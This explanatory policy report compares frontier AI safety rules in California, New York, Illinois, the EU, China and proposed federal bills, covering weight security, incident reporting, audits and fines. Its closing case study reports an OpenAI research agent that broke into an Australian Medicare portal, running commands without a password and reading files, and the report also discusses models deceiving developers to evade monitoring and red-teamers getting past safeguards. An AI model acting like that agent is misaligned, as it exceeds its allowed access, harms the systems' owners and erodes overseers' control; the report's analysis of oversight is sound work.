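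The lower levels require familiar measures, such as keeping few copies of the weights and restricting who can access them. Higher levels require specialised hardware and isolation from outside networks. RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years and require help from national security agencies.

Because the file of model weights is so large, a developer can slow its theft by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold it. Customers can still be served within such a limit, since a data centre sends them mostly text, which takes up very little space. At 100 megabits a second, the 800-gigabyte file would take almost 18 hours to copy, rather than 11 minutes, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025.

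Protecting model weights burdens developers, partly by slowing research, because staff who need permission to use the weights can run fewer experiments. If a model is stolen, the developer loses only its own business, while the public bears the risk of a hostile government or criminal group having it. Governments therefore have good reason to set minimum security standards rather than let each company choose its own. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set such standards for American weights stored abroad, but BIS removed the rule without replacing them.

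### Whether to restrict open weights

A ban on publishing powerful weights would go much further than 4E091. It would restrict access for Americans as well as foreigners, because a developer can't realistically keep a public download within one country.

The June case is the clearest example of the misuse argument. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours and add a new classifier before switching it back on. If it had published the weights, it could have done neither. Fable's classifiers are separate from the model, so anyone running the weights on their own computers could leave the classifiers out.

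Open weights also help rivals directly. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for a military intelligence tool. The case shows that such users are interested in open models, but it doesn't show that they gained much, because that model was already well behind the frontier. Publishing weights also makes distillation easier, because anyone copying the model can see the probability it assigns to every possible next word, not only the words it outputs.

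Researchers outside the large companies would lose the most from a ban. With the weights, they can study a model's internals and test how it responds to further training, which customers of a closed service usually can't do. Smaller companies would lose an alternative to paying OpenAI or Anthropic for every request, and hospitals or banks that don't want to send data elsewhere would have fewer models to run on their own machines. A ban would therefore protect the closed developers from competition, which is a reason to treat their support for one with caution.

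Free speech protections are a serious legal obstacle to export controls on model weights in the United States. In encryption cases that began in the 1990s, federal courts treated source code as protected speech. Weights are a less obvious case because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. No higher court has settled the question. Export regulations already exempt widely published software, an exemption that Harvard Law Review connects to the same constitutional value of free access to information.

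The best argument against a ban is that the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and American law can't stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing. A ban would withhold from the public only the capabilities an American model has beyond the best Chinese model already available. Most American open models today offer little or nothing beyond that, but a model at the closed frontier could be several months ahead, and somewhat further ahead in cyber capabilities.

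If a new model can find serious vulnerabilities that no open model can, delaying its publication by even a few months could give software companies time to repair them. This supports temporarily restricting models that tests show add unusually dangerous capabilities, rather than permanently banning models based on training compute. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, similarly advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights rather than restrict them at that time. To keep a capability from the public for longer, the United States would need China to restrict its own developers as well.

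## What baseline safety rules require of developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier developers. These laws mostly require a developer to write its own safety plan, follow it, and report on the results. None of them specifies which tests a developer must run or what result should stop a release. The EU's AI Act requires more testing and covers smaller models.

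The first of three state laws was California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act copies much of California's text word for word. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together set a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models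 in every state.

The table compares the laws as of early December 2026. The EU column combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, a detailed guide from July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
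| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Models | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | "Frontier models", on the California pattern | General-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
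| Harm in figures | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same as California | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | None |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Published by release | Published by release | Published before release | Sent to the AI Office |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
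| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on risk | No section in the act | Protects employees who raise safety concerns | General EU whistleblower directive |
| Security of weights | Described in the framework | Described in the framework | Framework covers cybersecurity | "Adequate" protection required |

### Which developers the laws cover

California sorts companies into two groups, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework. New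 York uses the same two groups, and its act applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Illinois also places most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

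The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to every provider, regardless of revenue. Providers must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy, with some relief for open models. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it.

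California and New York would require nothing of a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The model uses less than a third of their compute threshold, and revenue matters only for companies that have crossed it. Illinois modelled its act on the other two, so the result there should be the same. The model is at three times the EU threshold, so the developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The other EU duties would apply once it puts the model on the EU market.

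The developer's duties under the American state laws could change if it keeps training the model, because those laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Another 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP would take the model over the threshold. 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak would take about three weeks to do that much training. If the developer crossed the threshold in March 2027, California's and New York's duties for large developers would apply immediately. Illinois would require a disclosure statement and incident reports in 2027, and a published framework from January 2028.

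If the same developer instead had $400 million in revenue, it would not have to publish a framework in California or New York, however capable its model was.

### The dispute over thresholds

Supporters of compute thresholds like their simplicity. A developer can work out before training whether the law will apply, and outsiders can estimate the compute used from the number of chips and the length of the run. Only the legislature can update the definitions in California's law, but from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to do so. The department has to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it and whether others can verify that.

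The objection is that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. The states' 10^26 threshold has the same flaw as the abandoned export control on weights, which used the same figure. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 fall below even the EU's threshold. A company that has trained one very large model remains a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to publish a report on a later model that reaches the same ability with less compute.

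Distillation widens this gap, and New York's original bill was written to address that. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in compute to train. It also covered certain models with similar capabilities that cost only $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amendments replaced both tests with California's definitions, so a cheap model distilled from a dangerous one now falls outside the act.

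Revenue thresholds serve a different purpose, to avoid burdening companies that can't afford a compliance department. Revenue is easy to verify and hard to understate by much. But it doesn't measure the risk from a company's models, and a company funded by investors can train a frontier model before it sells anything. California's legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose "significant catastrophic risk" in the future and could require another law.

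A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous capability in tests. That would target the danger directly, but someone would have to test every plausible model before knowing whether the law applied, and a developer could avoid coverage by testing badly. The EU has a workable compromise. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is covered, but the developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. The EU can therefore exempt models the threshold wrongly covers and add ones it misses, provided that the Commission has staff who can judge a model's abilities. A state that kept its compute threshold and added a similar power would catch more of the models that matter without imposing duties on every start-up.

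### What counts as a catastrophe

California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have acted in one of three ways:

- It gave expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
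- With no meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- It escaped the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate (2026) used the same wording in its amending bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same opening words and figure of more than 50 people.

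These limits exclude many harms. If criminals used a model for thousands of separate frauds that cost victims $2 billion in total, the losses wouldn't count because no single incident would reach $1 billion. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, and the definition also excludes harm from information that a person could easily have found without AI. Discrimination, addiction to chatbots and job losses are outside the definition too, though other laws may apply to some of them.

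The EU's definition covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has no casualty figure and can cover harm that builds up gradually, but a developer can't tell from it how much harm is too much. The Code of Practice narrows the definition by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation has no counterpart in the American definitions.

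### The published framework

California requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects. The central ones are the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model potentially catastrophic, how it tests for them, and what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them. Others include the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

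SB 53 requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish this framework, so promises in it that were previously voluntary are now legally binding. A company that promised to delay any model with a certain capability and then released one would break the law even if the model did no damage.

This approach is weak because the developer also decides what it promises. SB 53 sets no minimum for how sensitive the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be, so a cautious company takes on stricter legal duties than a careless one. This could encourage developers to write vaguer plans. New York's wording may help a little, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's act also gives the state power to make rules. Illinois copied the framework requirement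 and added annual audits by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The EU's code gives developers less freedom. Signatories must define tiers of risk, explain in advance why they would accept the risk at each tier, and hold back a model whose risk is not acceptable. Developers still propose the tiers, but they send the framework to the AI Office, whose specialists can question it. The public sees less than in California, since the code requires a published summary only if it would help assess or reduce the risks.

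### Testing and disclosure before release

In California and New York, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report contains mostly product details, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. System cards, the technical documents that companies already publish with new models, can serve as the report.

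The report can come out on the same day as the model, so outsiders have no time to object before release. It also doesn't have to show that the model is safe, so a developer could report a worrying result and still release the model if its own framework allowed it.

Developers may redact the documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to explain the type of redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years.

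Companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before they sell it, so a report at release can come late. California therefore requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York has a similar requirement, but developers need the state's agreement to use a different schedule. Both states keep the summaries confidential.

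The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test those models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Under the code, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model that explains why its risks are acceptable.

### Reporting incidents

A developer that discovers in January 2027 that one of its models has caused a critical safety incident will have 72 hours to report it to New York and 15 days to report it to California. Illinois also sets a 72-hour limit, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments. In all three states, the limit falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that report goes to the police or another suitable authority. A developer operating nationally will have to meet the 72-hour limit, even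 though it may not yet understand what happened. California and New York let it amend the report later.

The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. California and New York list four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
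- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

A foreign government could therefore steal the weights of a leading model without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt. Most break-ins by AI agents like those of summer 2026 wouldn't trigger one either. The developer would have to report such a case only if the damage passed $1 billion or the agent's deception met the fourth test. These gaps are hard to justify, because a warning is most useful before anyone has been injured.

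The EU's code is better on this point. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death, and 15 to report other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The public will learn little about individual incidents in America. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028.

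### Whistleblowers and the security of weights

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

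An engineer outside the risk teams who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects only reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous practice can be legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who goes straight to a journalist.

The state laws set few requirements for securing model weights. A framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, but the acts set no standard comparable to RAND's five levels. Developers may still publish weights, because the requirement covers only unreleased ones, but publication counts as a release and so requires a transparency report. The AI Act requires "adequate" protection for the model and the equipment it runs on. Signatories to the code must name the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups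 that don't work for a state. They may leave out the leading state hacking agencies, even though those agencies have the most to gain from stealing a model.

### The federal proposals

Congress has not enacted comparable duties. The main House bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in July 2026, uses the states' 10^26 FLOP threshold and sorts developers into three tiers.

Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer would count as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would also have to publish a framework, register with the department and have a yearly audit of whether they followed their framework. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion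 in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* stresses that large developers below this threshold would have to show only that they complied with the plan they chose, not that the plan was adequate.

The spending test improves on a test of revenue alone. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft that preceded the bill used the states' $500 million revenue threshold. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would have escaped that draft's main duties. The July version would cover it once its revenue over three years passed $50 million. The developer in the earlier example, with revenue of $600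 million a year, would count as large if it had spent $1 billion on AI and trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. It could not count as very large, because its revenue over three years would be only $1.8 billion.

The bill would also close the gap in incident reporting by counting as incidents any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not someone was hurt. Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, so developers could no longer decide everything in them. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk keeps the states' figures but adds help with cyber weapons.

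Commerce could raise the compute and revenue thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which looks like a mistake. As developers find ways to get the same ability from less compute, more of the dangerous models will be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November. Instead, its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, spent that month revising it. According to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues, her version as of 1 December 2026 would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, where AI models help to build their successors with little human involvement. The state laws address this only through their summaries of risk from internal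 use, so a developer can comply without disclosing how much of its research is now done by AI. The revision would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

Senate negotiators are instead drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have to design these models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of some models. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks, and as of 14 September they had published no text.

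A duty of care would apply to a developer's conduct, so a company that followed a weak framework perfectly could still breach the duty if a careful developer would have done more. The duty would also cover new risks without a new statute. But developers would not know in advance exactly what the law required, and might find out only from a court or regulator after something had gone wrong. The duty would work better alongside minimum requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act, which would give developers a clearer idea of what reasonable care means.

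### China's filing rules

China requires companies to get official clearance before launching many AI services. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The requirement does not depend on training compute or revenue, so a small company's chatbot can need clearance while a far more capable model that is not offered to the Chinese public does not.

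The assessment mainly covers the content that the service produces for users. Its technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and also covers discrimination, commercial violations and privacy. Developers test the model with banks of questions, including some that it should refuse to answer. The assessment controls release more strictly than any of the American state laws, but it gives the regulator little information about the risks of a model that a company trains and uses only for its own research.

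## How safety rules are checked and enforced, and what they have changed

Most of what governments know about frontier models comes from the companies that build them. Stronger enforcement adds an outsider who tests the model or inspects the company's records, and the strongest lets a government fine the developer or stop a release. As of early December 2026, New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect and California's was less than a year old, so there is little evidence of their results. In the most useful test case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and California's law did not require the company to report it.

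### Self-reporting

Under the state laws, the developer decides whether an event was a critical safety incident, and the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of it. A company that never searches its records for misbehaving agents can't miss the deadline, and one that searches thoroughly will have more to report. A large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies incidents, but the laws set no standard for how thoroughly it must look.

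Employees are the main check on a company that doesn't report problems. In Illinois, employees who work on risk can call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In California, they can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, but only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of the state's act, according to Wilson Sonsini. Illinois and New York expressly bar private suits over violations.

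### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

Government laboratories can check a developer's claims by testing the model themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, does this work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models by agreement. Testers may get a model before its release. They give it dangerous tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and try to get past its safeguards.

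This work has led to fixes. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI says it corrected them within one business day. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time an expert needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

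Neither body can make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, so the developer decides what to submit, how early, and how much access to give. The House discussion draft of June 2026 would have given CAISI $300 million over three years and a firmer legal basis. CAISI's director would have overseen evaluations of American and competing foreign systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act of July instead gives most of the oversight to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private organisations to do the assessments. As of 14 September, the main dispute in the Senate talks was over who runs the tests. Stan reports that Senator Klobuchar wanted any deal to require developers to work with government experts.

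The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too, and no court can enforce it. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The record of the 2023 White House commitments suggests that companies will keep such promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for the promise to secure model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed. A signatory of the new accord could make its promises enforceable by writing them into its California framework.

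### What auditors may see, and who pays them

Illinois's yearly audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer chooses the auditor, and the state does not license auditors. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier-model safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

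Under the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed, the developer pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises without taking notes or copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish the report with redactions, and the copy it sends to the state is also redacted.

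California has taken the opposite approach, setting standards for auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

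Designated organisations may charge their clients reasonable market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. The act gives them no right of access, so what they can see depends on their contract with the client. A developer might still want an audit because a court can consider it as evidence if someone sues over harm from a model, though the audit does not settle the case.

Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. In a 2025 California Legislature analysis of an earlier version, the bill author's office compared such audits to financial ones. A developer that needs an audit under Illinois law could hire an organisation that California has vetted.

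The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit of large developers would follow almost the same terms as Illinois's, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives. Very large developers, which *Congress moves at tech pace* puts at roughly five companies, would also need a licensed verifier. The system would work as follows:

1. An applicant for a licence submits its proposed tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
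2. The developer gives the licensed verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier must disclose any material limit on that access.
3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
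5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

This check is much more demanding than Illinois's, because the verifier judges whether the safeguards are adequate. But the bill's standard is loose, since safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. If a verifier estimated that a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model would pass. Nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk well, and the developer gains from a high estimate of the benefits.

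### When auditors depend on their clients

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

The best evidence on remedies comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were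 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. An AI audit involves more judgement than measuring particulates, so repeat checks would be harder to do well, but the auditor's incentives are similar.

The American laws and bills adopt only some of these remedies. SB 813, the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit and Illinois's act all ban making an auditor's pay depend on its findings. This stops developers from openly paying for a favourable result, but auditors may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Under Secretary order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, and revoke the licence of a verifier that had approved inadequate safeguards. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent. But very large developers would still choose their own verifiers,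 and neither the FRONTIER Act nor Illinois's act requires them to change firms after a set number of years.

The market has about five very large clients, so a verifier that works for two of them could lose half its income by offending one. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This may persuade more firms to enter the market, but it removes one of the usual penalties for careless work.

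The Foundation for American Innovation argues that competition would help, because each verifier would build a track record and the market would attract former engineers from AI companies and experts from government institutes. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which private regulators compete to meet goals that the government sets. Concern for their reputation will keep verifiers strict only if someone other than the client judges them. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could have a perfect record for years. Former engineers may still own shares in the companies they assess.

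A better design would have the Commerce Department collect the fees and assign the verifiers. The bill already lets the department charge large developers for registration, so this would be a modest extension.

### Fines and developers' revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. The table compares the largest possible fines with that figure and with the states' $500 million threshold, using this formula:

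days of revenue = fine ÷ annual revenue × 365

| Penalty | Maximum | Time to earn it at $20 billion a year | Time to earn it at $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, each violation | $1 million | 26 minutes | 18 hours |
| New York and Illinois, each repeat violation | $3 million | 79 minutes | 2 days |
| FRONTIER Act, incident report 26 days late | $26 million | 11 hours | 19 days |
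| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days | At least 11 days |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that Illinois kept its maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would cap penalties at $1 million per violation and count each day as a new violation.

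Fines of this size would hardly affect a large developer's decision to release a model. If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue lost 1% of it by waiting a week, it would lose $200 million, or 200 times California's maximum fine for one violation. A public finding that the company had broken a safety law could cost it far more than the fine in lost customers or later lawsuits. But that depends on the state bringing a case, and the fine alone gives a cautious company little protection against a reckless competitor. The EU's percentage-based fines grow with the company, so they are a better example for the states to follow than a higher fixed sum.

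### Powers to stop a release

California, New York and Illinois can't block the release of a model. New York's original bill would have banned developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act dropped the ban.

The European Commission has had such a power since 2 August 2026, when it gained authority to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. A provider that refuses risks the 3% fine. Providers can challenge the Commission's orders in the EU's courts. The orders do not directly affect sales outside the EU.

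In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one its developer uses only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within another 30. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it with a new finding each time. Companies that broke an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

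The prison term probably matters more than the fine, since $10 million is only about 18% of a day's revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year.

The bill would also restrain the government by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The export directive that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June came with no published evidence. Under the bill, a similar order would have needed a written finding to last beyond 45 days. An administration could still try to avoid this by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign militaries. The developer would also have little protection at first, because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

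The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and later revisions could change any of these terms. The Senate's draft would also let a developer challenge a blocked release in federal court, Stan reports, but as of mid-September the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed others, and created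 a small test file.

*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) describes the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

The break-in happened on 18 June in California, which was early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, Australian time. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gets 84 days by counting from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, the delay was 83 days, 54 of them before OpenAI documented the incident and 29 after.

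The table assumes that each reporting deadline started on 12 August.

| Rule | Status at the time | Report due | Days late on 10 September | Reportable incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 27 August | 14 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | 15 August | 26 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | 15 August | 26 | No |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | In force for signatories | 17 August | 24 | Doubtful |
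| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | 15 August | 26 | Arguably |

The case does not appear to meet any of the four state definitions. Nobody took or changed OpenAI's model weights. The agent carried out something like a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the acts listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, but it caused nothing near $1 billion in damage or 50 serious injuries. If OpenAI lost control of the agent, nobody was hurt as a result. The fourth definition doesn't fit either, because the published accounts describe the agent getting around the website's blocks, not deceiving OpenAI.

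The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control, even without an injury. But the bill doesn't define the term, so OpenAI could argue that it never lost control of an agent it could stop at any time. The EU's code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but a breach that exposed file names and aggregate statistics may not be serious enough. The code is also meant for models on the EU market, and this was an internal model that acted in Australia.

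OpenAI could also dispute when the deadline began. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act start the deadline when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. The company told the Australian government that it had spent the time after August "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

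Even a prompt report would not necessarily have reached Australia. Under these American rules, developers report to a state or federal authority and don't have to tell the victim. If a 72-hour rule had applied to the case and required notifying the victim, Australia would have heard on day 57 instead of day 83. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed, so a duty to monitor agents would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

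The recipient was also slow. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it. Governments that want early warnings need to monitor the inboxes that receive them more closely.

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed the people affected much sooner, even if it had only partial information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended.

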